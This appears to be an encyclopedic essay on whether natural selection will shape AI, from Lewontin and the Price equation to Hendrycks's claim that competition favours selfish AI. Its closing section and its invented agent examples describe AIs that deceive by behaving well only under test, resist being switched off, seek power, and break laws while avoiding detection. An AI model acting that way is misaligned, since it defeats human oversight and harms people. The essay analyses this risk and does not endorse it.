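# Natural Selection and AI: Whether Evolutionary Pressure Constrains the Future of Machine Intelligence

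## What natural selection is and where it could act on AI

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin proposed it in 1859 to explain how plants and animals become suited to their surroundings. Biologists have since restated it in terms general enough to cover molecules, languages and commercial products. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) draw on the same theory but disagree about whether it applies to AI and what would follow if it did. AI systems differ from one another, developers and customers keep some and drop others, and new systems resemble old ones. Some writers conclude from this that natural selection will shape AI whatever its makers intend. Others answer that people do the selecting, as dog breeders do, and can go on choosing what they want.

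### Three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to what he called its logical skeleton. It has three parts, which other writers now call Lewontin's conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in their traits.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members.
3. Differences in fitness: some variants leave more offspring than others.

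Fitness here means the rate at which a variant gains copies or persists relative to its rivals, not its health or merit.

Nothing in the list refers to genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of chromosomes, other material in the cell, or culture. Natural selection doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total.

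Natural selection also doesn't require living things. Lewontin described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced mutant molecules, and under some conditions the mutants multiplied faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Much of the argument about AI depends on the fact that a variant's fitness varies with its environment, so whoever controls the environment influences that fitness.

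The logic of natural selection applies at every scale from molecules to ecosystems, but in 1970 Lewontin found almost no direct evidence of selection on units other than the individual organism, and he thought it remarkable that biologists accepted the idea so readily. Showing that a population of AI systems meets the three conditions is also easy, but it establishes only that selection can happen, not how strong it is or what it favours.

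Variation, heredity and differences in fitness do not guarantee that a population will change. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents, while short individuals have offspring as short as themselves. The two effects can cancel out, leaving the average height unchanged.

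### Who does the selecting

Lewontin's conditions also don't specify why one variant does better than another. The cause may be the weather or a breeder's choice, so spaniels satisfy the conditions as well as wolves do. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich stress in *The Selfish Machine* that the conditions hold even when intelligent agents completely determine the criteria of selection.

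*Selection by Man*, a chapter Darwin published in 1868, distinguishes "methodical" from "unconscious" selection. In methodical selection, someone sets out to change a breed according to a standard fixed in advance. Merino breeders in Saxony, for example, laid each lamb on a table to examine its wool, kept the finest, and repeated the inspection twice more before they let an animal breed. Unconscious selection happens when people keep the animals they value most and destroy the rest, with no thought of altering the breed. A man who breeds from his best pointers may only want good dogs, but over generations he changes the breed. Darwin held that unconscious selection shades into methodical selection, and that only extreme cases can be clearly separated. Natural selection, in his narrower use of the term, does not require anyone to choose.

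Both human kinds count as artificial selection, since people decide which variants reproduce. Blind selection is selection that no agent with foresight directs. An AI company that tests ten versions of a model against a written standard and releases the best one is selecting methodically. Its customers are more like the owner of the pointers. By renewing their subscriptions to whichever chatbot they enjoy, they may change what the next chatbot is like without ever thinking about it. A program that copies itself across a network with nobody in charge of it would be under blind selection.

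Darwin wrote that natural selection still operates to some extent on domestic animals, independently of the breeder's will and sometimes against it.

### The arithmetic

In 1970 George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. With average fitness written out, it reads:

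Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the value of some trait in one member of the population. It can be a measurement, such as height, or 1 for having the trait and 0 for lacking it. The average trait value is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. A member's fitness, w, is the number of copies or descendants it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance of fitness and trait, Cov(w, z), is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such association. Δz, without the bar, is the difference in the trait between a member and its descendants. E means the average over all members, so E(wΔz) weights each member's difference by the number of descendants it leaves.

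The covariance is the selection term. The other, the transmission term, covers any change in the trait between parent and offspring.

Price's equation can be derived in a few lines. The average trait in the new population is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, because each old member contributes w descendants with trait value z + Δz. Subtracting the old average z̄ leaves (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ plus E(wΔz)/w̄, and E(wz) − w̄z̄ is by definition the covariance of w and z. The derivation uses no biology. The biologist Andy Gardner explains in *Price's equation made clear* (2020) that the result is an identity that follows from definitions and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to the footballer's promise to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation is useful because anyone who uses it to describe selection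 must name the population, the trait and the measure of fitness, and must separate selection from everything else that changes a population.

As an invented example, suppose companies have deployed 100 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Twenty bend rules when it helps to finish a job, and 80 keep the rules. The rule-benders get slightly better results, so customers order more of them. For every 10 in use in one cycle, there are 11 in the next, which is a fitness of 1.1. The number of rule-keepers stays the same, which is a fitness of 1.0. Each new agent is an exact copy of an existing one.

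Let z be 1 for a rule-bender and 0 for a rule-keeper. Then z̄ is 0.20, and w̄ is (20 × 1.1 + 80 × 1.0)/100, or 1.02. The covariance is 0.22 − 1.02 × 0.20, or 0.016. The transmission term is zero because the copies are exact. The change in z̄ is therefore 0.016/1.02, about 0.016, and the rule-benders' share rises from 20% to about 21.6%. A direct count gives the same share, 22 out of 102.

This seemingly harmless difference compounds. The ratio of rule-benders to rule-keepers starts at one to four and grows by a factor of 1.1 each cycle, so it must grow fourfold for the two groups to be equal. It has grown 3.80 times after 14 cycles and 4.18 times after 15, so rule-benders become the majority in the fifteenth cycle. By then there are about 84 rule-benders and still 80 rule-keepers, since none have been withdrawn.

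If audits find and remove a fraction a of the rule-benders each cycle, the rule-benders' fitness drops to 1.1 × (1 − a). This is below 1.0 when a exceeds 1/11, so audits that remove more than one rule-bender in eleven reverse the trend, while weaker audits only slow it.

| Cycle | Rule-benders' share, no audits | Audits remove 1 in 20 | Audits remove 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
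| 1 | 21.6% | 20.7% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 28.7% | 23.8% | 11.7% |
| 15 | 51.1% | 32.6% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 81.4% | 48.4% | 0.5% |

People who expect competition to spoil AI can cite the arithmetic showing that a small advantage is enough, given time, while people who expect humans to stay in charge can cite the same arithmetic to show that a modest audit is enough to reverse it. They disagree about facts that no equation supplies: how large the advantage of bad behaviour is, how much of that behaviour auditors catch, and whether auditors will keep catching it once the remaining agents are the ones that got past the last audit.

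So far the transmission term has been zero. Suppose that there are no audits, but that developers retrain the copies before release, which turns some copies of rule-benders into rule-keepers. If about 7% of them change, the transmission term cancels the selection term and the share stays at 20%, even though customers still prefer rule-benders.

Different processes can produce the same trend, so an observer who infers the cause from the trend can be badly wrong. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they picked teachers at random but forgot a few details. In a third, they preferred teachers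 with the most complicated songs but could not quite reproduce them. Songs became simpler in all three versions, along almost identical curves, even though selection in the third steadily favoured complexity.

Nettle argues that genes rarely change in a consistent direction as they are passed on, because DNA is copied the same way whatever it encodes. The transmission term, which measures such change, is therefore close to zero on average. People do change what they pass on, and so do AI developers, who seldom release a new model that is merely a copy of the old one. If chatbots grew more flattering from one release to the next, the reason might be that customers drop the blunt ones, or that each round of training makes chatbots more flattering whatever customers do. Only the first would be selection among products, and the two causes would need different remedies.

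### Paradigm cases and marginal ones

Rabbits meet Lewontin's conditions, and chain restaurants do too, to some extent, but few people expect chain restaurants to evolve anything like an eye. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith accounts for this difference by treating how Darwinian a population is as a matter of degree. He places each population in a space with several dimensions. Paradigm cases, where selection can build complicated new structures, occupy one region. Marginal cases, which meet the conditions to some degree but where selection produces little, lie elsewhere. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five of the dimensions and notes that Godfrey-Smith called the list "obviously incomplete". Three of the five matter most for AI, along with one that Boudry and Friederich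 add.

Natural selection first requires copying that is accurate but not perfect. If offspring differ too much from their parents, each improvement is lost before the next can build on it, a failure biologists call error catastrophe. If copying is perfect, there is nothing new to select. Living cells fall between these extremes. According to figures cited by Boudry and Friederich, cells with a nucleus make at most about one lasting error per ten billion base pairs of DNA in a generation. Computers also copy files with very few errors, and a random error in a program is not an obvious source of improvements. Boudry and Friederich therefore ask where variation among AI systems would come from, and whether designers would introduce it deliberately.

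A fitness landscape is smooth to the degree that small changes in a trait cause small changes in fitness. A population can improve step by step on a smooth landscape, but on a rugged one, as Massimo Pigliucci explains in a review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a small change can raise or lower fitness unpredictably, and gradual adaptation stalls. Engineers can sometimes get around this because they partly understand how their systems work and can replace a whole design at once. This makes technological change faster and less like evolution.

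Selection also depends on how much a thing's success comes from its intrinsic traits. A deer with long legs may survive by outrunning wolves, while a deer killed by lightning is just unlucky. The less success depends on intrinsic traits, the more a population drifts at random. Pigliucci applies this to culture, where a tune may spread because a record company has money for advertising, whatever the tune is like. Similarly, an AI model may reach millions of people because its maker also sells their office software.

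Boudry and Friederich also consider the direction of inheritance. In the clearest cases of natural selection, inheritance is vertical. Traits pass from a few parents to their offspring, and lines of descent, or lineages, form a branching tree. Inheritance is horizontal when traits pass between contemporaries, as when bacteria exchange genes or companies borrow each other's ideas. AI developers borrow freely from each other, so lineages merge and it becomes hard to say which is competing with which. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection then has much less effect.

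There is no standard way to measure any of these dimensions. O'Connor imagines one population whose whole fitness landscape is moderately smooth and another whose landscape is half flat and half jagged. Averaging could give both the same score, though they would evolve very differently. Godfrey-Smith responded to the measurement problem by using only rough grades, such as high and low, and treating the space these dimensions define as an aid to thinking. The space cannot be used to calculate that AI is, say, 40% Darwinian, but it does help explain why meeting Lewontin's conditions tells us so little.

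Populations can also move through the space. An animal's cells descend from cells that once lived and competed on their own. Within the animal, only the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, leaves descendants in the next generation, so the fate of any other cell depends mostly on its position in the body. Godfrey-Smith calls this "de-Darwinizing". It brings selection under control, but imperfectly. Lewontin described tumours as natural selection among cells, in which types that have escaped the body's controls crowd out the normal ones.

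### Three places where selection could act

Talk of "the evolution of AI" runs together processes that lie far apart in this space.

One of them happens inside training. A modern AI model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these repeatedly to improve the model's performance on its tasks, and it resembles Darwinian selection in that helpful changes are kept. Godfrey-Smith, however, distinguishes processes in which successful variants spread by reproducing from those in which a central mechanism retains them. Trial-and-error learning is of the second kind, because a successful behaviour doesn't reproduce; the brain produces more behaviour like it. Ordinary training is also of the second kind, since it adjusts a single model that has no population of rivals. Genetic algorithms are one exception. They keep a population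 of candidate programs, copy the better ones with variations and discard the rest, all inside an environment that people have set up and can shut down.

Selection could also act between releases, on models and products. The population is the many systems that companies offer at once. A model is copied when it is deployed more widely or used to build the next one, and its fitness depends on what developers approve and customers buy. People decided what would follow OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Boudry and Friederich observe that it did not produce its successor by roaming free and making slightly altered copies of itself. This selection is artificial, partly methodical and partly unconscious. The inheritance is heavily horizontal, and the transmission term is large.

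The last place natural selection could act on AI is among programs that copy themselves. An AI system that could obtain computing power and install itself there without permission would no longer depend on anyone's decision to keep it. Boudry and Friederich call such systems feral, by analogy with farm animals that have escaped and breed on their own. Inheritance would be mostly vertical, from a program to its copies. Success would depend largely on what the program could do, and selection would be blind unless the programs planned their own development. But copying alone is not enough for natural selection. Most computer viruses multiply very well but do not evolve, because their copies do not vary.

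Selection at one level can work against selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* whose altered particles multiply at the expense of normal ones inside a cell, but a mould with only altered particles dies. Selection among particles favours the mutant, selection among moulds favours the normal type, and each limits the other. A company might likewise train its models to refuse dangerous requests and then lose customers to a company that does not. Whether refusal became more or less common across the market would depend on whether selection in training or selection by customers was stronger.

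### A tool or a constraint

The disagreement about AI is over whether selection is a tool or a constraint. On the first view, intelligent agents can set selection up, aim it and stop it, as breeders do and as programmers do with genetic algorithms, so the results depend on what those agents want. Boudry and Friederich take roughly this view of present AI, which they call domesticated because people control its reproduction. On the second view, whatever spreads more successfully than its rivals will dominate the future, regardless of what anyone intends. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues along these lines that competition will favour selfish AI.

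Both views are partly right. A breeder decides what happens in the kennel, but breeders also compete with each other, and one whose dogs nobody buys will soon go out of business. The dispute is over whether anyone can govern the competition among the selectors.

Both views appear in the text that began the comparison, Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863). A newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, signed "Cellarius". Butler, later known as a novelist, traced the pocket watch back to the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century as if it were an animal with ancestors. He suggested that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. Machines could not reproduce without human help, and in one passage Butler expected that they would always need it.

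Butler expected people to go on improving machines because it was in their interest, and perhaps to give them the means to reproduce for the same reason. Humans would end up as the inferior race, though treated well, as horses and dogs are. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

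## The view that humans are trapped by Darwinian logic

Butler suspected that people were already the servants of their machines. Some later writers say much the same about people and natural selection. In their view, natural selection made us and still governs our future, so our choices matter less than we think.

This view can refer to two different claims. The motive claim is that selection built our desires, so acting on them serves its ends and not our own. The competition claim is that rivalry between people, firms and states rewards whoever gives up a value that the others still honour, until nobody can honour it without losing out. Neither claim implies the other. A clothing factory with a generous owner will still close if it pays its workers double what its rivals pay, while a hermit may have greedy instincts but competes with nobody.

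*The Darwinian Trap* (2024), by the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn, contains both claims. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, makes the claim about motive when it describes humans as "intrinsically wired" to seek short-term success, but most of Rönn's examples do not depend on that claim.

### Competition without villains

In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, a summary of the book, Rönn uses the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that reward short-sighted behaviour and do widespread harm over time. Scientists have a reason to make their results look better than they are when they must publish often. Small countries that cut taxes to attract capital push other countries to cut theirs. Fishing fleets on the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, kept catching cod until the stock collapsed. Rönn wants readers to look at these pressures instead of blaming individuals. Sacking the offenders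 would achieve little, because their successors would face the same rewards.

The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar case in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander imagines rats that reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to forage then loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art, though no rat wanted that outcome. Alexander generalizes that when competitors can give up something they value for an advantage, those who do so prosper and the rest die out. Once every competitor has given it up, they have all lost something they valued and none has an advantage over the others.

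In another of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches the filter off earns $999, while everyone else earns $699. That farmer gains $299, and the gain would be the same however many others had already switched theirs off.

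Rönn considers races for resources and for weapons the most dangerous traps, and holds that past some point a state cannot opt out. To see why, consider an invented example in which two states each have 100 units of wealth and an army costs 20. A state with an army can take 40 from a state without one, but if both have armies, neither can take anything from the other.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
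| A disarms | A has 100, B has 100 | A has 60, B has 120 |
| A arms | A has 120, B has 60 | A has 80, B has 80 |

Whatever B does, A ends up 20 better off by arming, and the same is true of B. So both arm and each finishes with 80, when each could have had 100. Game theorists call this an inefficient Nash equilibrium because neither state can do better by changing alone, but both would gain by changing together.

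So far this involves choice, not selection. Two governments that can read the table will arm, and neither dies out. Selection occurs when there are many states and the poorer ones disappear or copy the richer ones. If such states meet in random pairs, armed states average 20 more than disarmed ones, whatever the mix. Armed states therefore take over, and the average wealth of all states falls from 100 to 80. This version of the competition claim is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to be selfish or even to understand the game.

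The trap depends on the figures. It would disappear if conquest brought in less than an army costs, because arming would then lose money against any neighbour. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still exists as a state. A treaty that reliably fined a state more than 20 for arming would also remove the trap.

Alexander lists four limits on traps: spare resources, physical constraints (starved workers produce little), the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination through enforceable agreements. He expects technology to erode the first three. Coordination is the remaining hope, but the officials who enforce agreements face traps of their own because they also compete for jobs and votes.

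Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the essay seems to assume complete selfishness, and suggests that even 95% selfishness would change the outcome. In the lake example, it wouldn't. A farmer who counts each dollar that others lose as five cents would weigh about $50 of harm against a gain of $299, and would still pollute. Norms of friendship and family can restrain farmers more than private sympathy does. If the neighbours shun polluters, the trap disappears once being shunned costs a farmer more than $299 a month.

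### Rebels against their genes

The best-known reply to the motive claim comes from Richard Dawkins, whom many readers take to be its champion. *The Selfish Gene* (1976) presents living things as vehicles that genes build to get themselves copied, but the original edition ends by declaring that humans, alone on Earth, can rebel against their selfish replicators. Dawkins argued that people have foresight, which genes lack. In notes to the 1989 edition, he pointed out that people rebel in a small way whenever they use contraception.

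The psychologist Keith Stanovich develops this idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He argues that part of the mind runs automatically and pursues goals that natural selection set fairly directly, such as satisfying a craving for fat and sugar. Deliberate reasoning is less tightly constrained, because genes cannot specify a response to every situation in advance. People can therefore notice when a goal serves their genes at their own expense, and choose their own interests instead. Stanovich also warns that ideas spread by copying, as genes do, so someone who rejects the goals that serve their genes may have picked up others that are no better for them.

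Contraception is good evidence that people don't necessarily pursue the ends of natural selection, even though selection may well have built their motives. If people had inherited a desire to leave as many descendants as possible, few would have bought cheap contraceptives. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews several evolutionary explanations for small families. According to one, selection gave people a drive for sex and status but no particular aim about family size, and contraception cut the link between sex and children. According to another, small families are a long-term strategy, because children who receive more from their parents go on to leave more descendants. Colleran found no evidence of this long-term gain in descendants.

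Whole populations have also come to have fewer children. In the demographic transition, a country's child mortality falls and then its birth rate does. Women worldwide had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and 2.3 in the United Nations' 2024 estimates, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Darwin got the idea of natural selection from conditions in which far more children were born than could survive. Boudry and Friederich treat the transition as an escape from those conditions, and they are right that selection has become much less cruel. But selection doesn't require scarcity, as Lewontin's well-fed bacteria showed. It can continue even when nearly every child survives, because families still differ in how many children they have.

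Boudry and Friederich describe how the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2017) saw a similar escape in culture, applying Godfrey-Smith's notion of "de-Darwinizing" to it. When people copy songs, rituals and beliefs without much thought, the catchiest variants spread, whether or not they benefit anyone. Over the past few centuries, people have increasingly designed their culture instead. They deliberately look for improvements and understand more of what they are making, as when lawyers codify customs or instrument makers refine a piano.

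Dennett's argument addresses the competition claim in a way that Dawkins's and Stanovich's do not. A farmer who sees through every selfish impulse still shares a lake with 999 others, but the rules for using the lake are part of culture, and people can redesign them. Better rules may not spread, however. Governments adopt fishing quotas one at a time, and fleets under a strict quota may lose business to fleets under a lax one.

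### Whether the rebels will be outnumbered

Having few children is the clearest way to defy selection, but selection also acts most directly on family size. Suppose that out of 100 women, 95 come from family lines that average 0.7 daughters per woman and 5 from lines that average 1.3, and that daughters always keep the average of their mothers' line. The number of women falls for five generations, to about 35. By then women from the large-family lines outnumber the others by about 19 to 16, and the population grows from there, although nobody has been forced to have more or fewer children.

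*Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that people from larger families tend to have more children themselves. Some of this link is genetic. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation, within one population at one time, that genetic differences account for. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites a study of Danish twins in which the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before the demographic transition and rose to 0.4 to 0.5 during it. A likely reason is that, once people could choose how many children to have, differences in how much they wanted children began to affect how many they had.

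Collins and Page also cite Danish figures on people born in 1968 and 1969. Those with four or more siblings made up 8.8% of the group but had 15.1% of its children by the end of 1994. These figures probably overstate the effect, because nobody in the group was older than 26 at the time and people from large families may have started having children earlier.

To see what heritability would do to world population, Collins and Page altered the United Nations' forecasting model. The original assumes that once a country has completed the transition, its fertility hovers around a long-term average. They replaced that assumption with an equation that breeders use:

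Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and Δf is its change over five years. Heritability, h², is 0.3, and g is the number of five-year steps in a generation, set at six. θ is the average size of the family a child comes from. It is larger than f because each large family accounts for more children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the women average 2 children, but the four children come from families that average 2.5.

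Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of random events. For that distribution, θ is always one more than f. The equation therefore adds 0.3/6, or 0.05, to fertility every five years indefinitely, however low fertility has fallen. This comes to 0.3 of a child per generation.

With this change, the model's median forecast for world fertility at the end of the century rose from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and its forecast for world population in 2100 rose from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. Forecast European fertility rose to 2.46. Collins and Page estimated a less than 5% chance that world population would stabilise this century. They acknowledged that they had assumed no new shocks or lifestyles that would reduce births, and that such changes were plausible.

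Births have since fallen much faster than that. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gave an 80% probability that world population would peak within the century. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude that world fertility is probably already below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. They attribute most of the decline to poor and middle-income countries and to women with less money and schooling, the groups that demographers had expected to keep the average up. According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, their model projects that world population will peak in 2056, three decades before the United Nations' date. Red Star News (2026), in a Chinese-language report on the paper, gives their estimate of world fertility as about 2.2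 births per woman or lower, and says that fertility is falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them.

The world has therefore already reached roughly the level that Collins and Page forecast for the 2090s. This doesn't refute the idea that selection favours larger families, since their model shows world fertility turning upwards only around 2060, according to Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*. But it does show that selection is weak compared with everything else that affects births. Between the early 2010s and 2026, world fertility fell by about 0.3, as much as their equation adds in thirty years. One of them, replying on Overcoming Bias, called it a fair question whether fertility will climb back above replacement at all.

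### Children who leave

Besides outpacing selection for a while, culture can draw children away from the families that selection favours. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) modelled this possibility in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Suppose that women in a high-fertility group have F daughters on average, that a fraction p of those daughters keep to the group's ways, and that nobody joins from outside. The group's size is then multiplied by p × F each generation, so it shrinks if p × F is below 1. In the invented example above, F was 1.3 and every daughter stayed. If a quarter of them left, p × F would be 0.975, and the line would shrink instead of taking over.

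Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which daughters can switch from high to low fertility or from low to high. High-fertility women average 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women 0.33. Among daughters of high-fertility mothers, 80% have high fertility themselves, compared with 25% among daughters of low-fertility mothers. Although daughters tend to take after their mothers, the population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

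A small change would reverse that result. If 82% of the high-fertility daughters stayed instead of 80%, the same population would grow. Staying may also run in families. If temperament or upbringing makes some daughters more likely to stay, they will pass that on to their own children, and the fraction who stay will rise. The model proves that inherited family size doesn't guarantee growth, but it cannot show that decline will last. Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a group with many children and few leavers may still emerge.

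Their evidence about existing groups is more convincing. They compared how many children successive generations of women had by age 30 in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births. The number fell in all but two countries. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, divided by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but the number fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. If even the most fertile groups drop below replacement, selection can still change the population's makeup, but the population will shrink.

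The link between parents' and children's family sizes may also be weakening, though the evidence conflicts. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link halved in France between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s. Most earlier studies of developed countries had found it steady or growing.

Colleran discusses a model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), as do Collins and Page. In the model, children inherit preferences from their parents but can pick up a lifestyle from anyone. A new lifestyle with few children spreads fast at first. People who still want large families then leave more descendants, and fertility recovers. Fertility stays low only if new lifestyles with few children keep appearing faster than selection can favour people who resist them. Collins and Page add that each new lifestyle would have to differ in kind from those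 that the growing part of the population already resists. To keep fertility low, culture must therefore not only change faster than genes but also keep favouring small families, and nothing guarantees that it will.

### One person's freedom and everyone's descendants

Dawkins and Stanovich are right that a woman who decides not to have children has defied selection completely, whatever happens later. This is compatible with the question Collins and Page ask, which is who will be alive in 2200. Her decision affects that because it makes any inherited inclination that led to it slightly rarer. A rebound in births would not mean that people had lost their freedom to choose. If people in 2200 have large families because they enjoy children, they will be doing as they please, just as childless people do now.

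The competition claim is also about populations, but the competition it describes affects individuals differently. A couple without children usually lose nothing when their neighbours have five, so people can defy selection over family size for as long as they like. A state that disarms beside a hostile neighbour may suffer for it within the year. However, two governments can recognise that they are in an arms race and stop it by signing a treaty with inspections. Families have no such remedy, because they do not know that they are competing and only an authority that decided who may have children could end their contest.

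## The view that competition will select for selfish AI

Companies that build and use AI are more like the two arming states than like families choosing how many children to have. They know that they are competing, and one that holds back may lose its customers within a year or two. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from this rivalry. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his argument runs as follows:

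1. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in the development of AI.
3. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour, whatever the motive. A thing is selfish if it acts in ways that spread its own kind of information, often harming others. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. The fluke does this because it needs to get inside the animal, and it bears the ant no malice. By the same standard, an AI that takes someone's job is behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a person is. Hendrycks also applies the word to AIs that help one another but not humans.

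Older accounts of AI danger often involved a single powerful system with a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks thinks a paperclip maximiser would do poorly among rival AIs that did not share its goal. He fears a slower process, in which people hand over one task after another until nothing depends on them. Some developers making their AIs safe would not be enough, he thinks, because others would build less altruistic AIs that outcompete the safe ones.

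### How AI meets the three conditions

Hendrycks expects there to be many AIs that vary widely, because armies, companies and private users want different things. Several AIs can also work in parallel. A population of exact copies would be fragile, since a flaw found in one copy would exist in all of them.

Heredity is less obvious, because AI models don't have offspring. Hendrycks calls this condition "retention" and argues that it requires similarity, not reproduction. The Price equation compares one round with the next, so anything that makes later AIs resemble earlier ones is enough. Retention can occur even between competitors. Google's Chrome browser became so successful that Microsoft, which had long promoted its own Internet Explorer, now bases its Edge browser on the same underlying technology.

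In the Future of Life Institute's June 2023 podcast *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans*, the host objected that developers often train a new model from scratch, without reusing the old one's parameters. Hendrycks answered that developers reuse designs, data and training environments, and that AIs can also imitate and train one another. This is enough for selection to occur, but its effect may be small. In the breeder's equation, which Collins and Page used, change is proportional to heritability, so a trait that is a tenth as heritable will change a tenth as fast under the same selection.

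The remaining condition, differences in fitness, is easy to meet because customers are more likely to adopt AIs that are accurate and cheap. Hendrycks concludes that the only open question is how intense selection will be. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many varieties, or if companies and countries compete hard.

Hendrycks draws his evidence that competition already outweighs caution from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. Hendrycks sees in this history developers steadily giving up control in exchange for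 performance. They did give up control, but the change also made AI safer in some respects, since a robot with common sense is less likely to put a cat in the oven, as Hendrycks concedes in the podcast.

Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve far faster than living things, because the pace of evolution depends on how quickly generations pass. A human generation takes decades. AIs that could edit their own code might make hundreds or thousands of changes an hour, so millions or billions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime. In the earlier example, a 10% advantage gave rule-bending agents a majority after 15 cycles. That would take 15 years if customers chose once a year, but under a minute at a thousand cycles an hour.

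But each cycle of selection requires a test of which variant does better, and a company may need months to find out whether an agent has served it well. However many edits the agent makes in that time, the company has selected only once. Selection could be as fast as Hendrycks describes only if the test results came equally fast, as they might if AIs dealt mainly with other AIs.

### The agent told not to get caught

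Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, with limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agent "don't break the law", while a less careful one says "don't get caught breaking the law". The two agents behave alike most of the time, but when a crime would be profitable and is unlikely to be discovered, only the agent with the looser instruction can commit it. Its owner gets better results, and rivals copy the arrangement or fall behind. Agents with looser limits become more common, even though nobody set out to create agents that break the law.

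Suppose an illegal shortcut earns $100,000, the authorities detect one in 20, and the fine is $1 million. Fines average $50,000 per shortcut, leaving an average profit of $50,000. If the authorities detected one in five, the shortcut would lose $100,000 on average, and a shrewd agent would obey the law. An agent willing to break the law therefore does at least as well as one that isn't, provided it judges the odds correctly and nobody can tell the two apart. If customers can tell, they may prefer the law-abiding agent because it won't cheat them either.

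Hendrycks expects several traits to spread because they make people keep an AI or give it more to do.

| Trait | Why it would help an AI spread |
|---|---|
| Being useful | People adopt AIs that serve them well |
| Only seeming useful | People judge by what they can see, so an AI gains by telling them what they already believe |
| Deception | An AI that behaves well only during tests gets through them and stays in use |
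| Self-preservation | An AI that is hard to switch off lasts longer |
| Power-seeking | An AI with more money and influence achieves more for its owner, who then relies on it more |
| Emotional appeal | People who have grown attached to an AI object to its destruction |

Selection can favor self-preservation in AIs even if they do not scheme. Some AIs will be easy to switch off, while others will run power grids or manage people's daily lives. People will switch off the easy ones more often, so the survivors will tend to be those that are hard to remove. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), a magazine version of the argument, Hendrycks gives this as a reason we may not be able to rely on an off switch.

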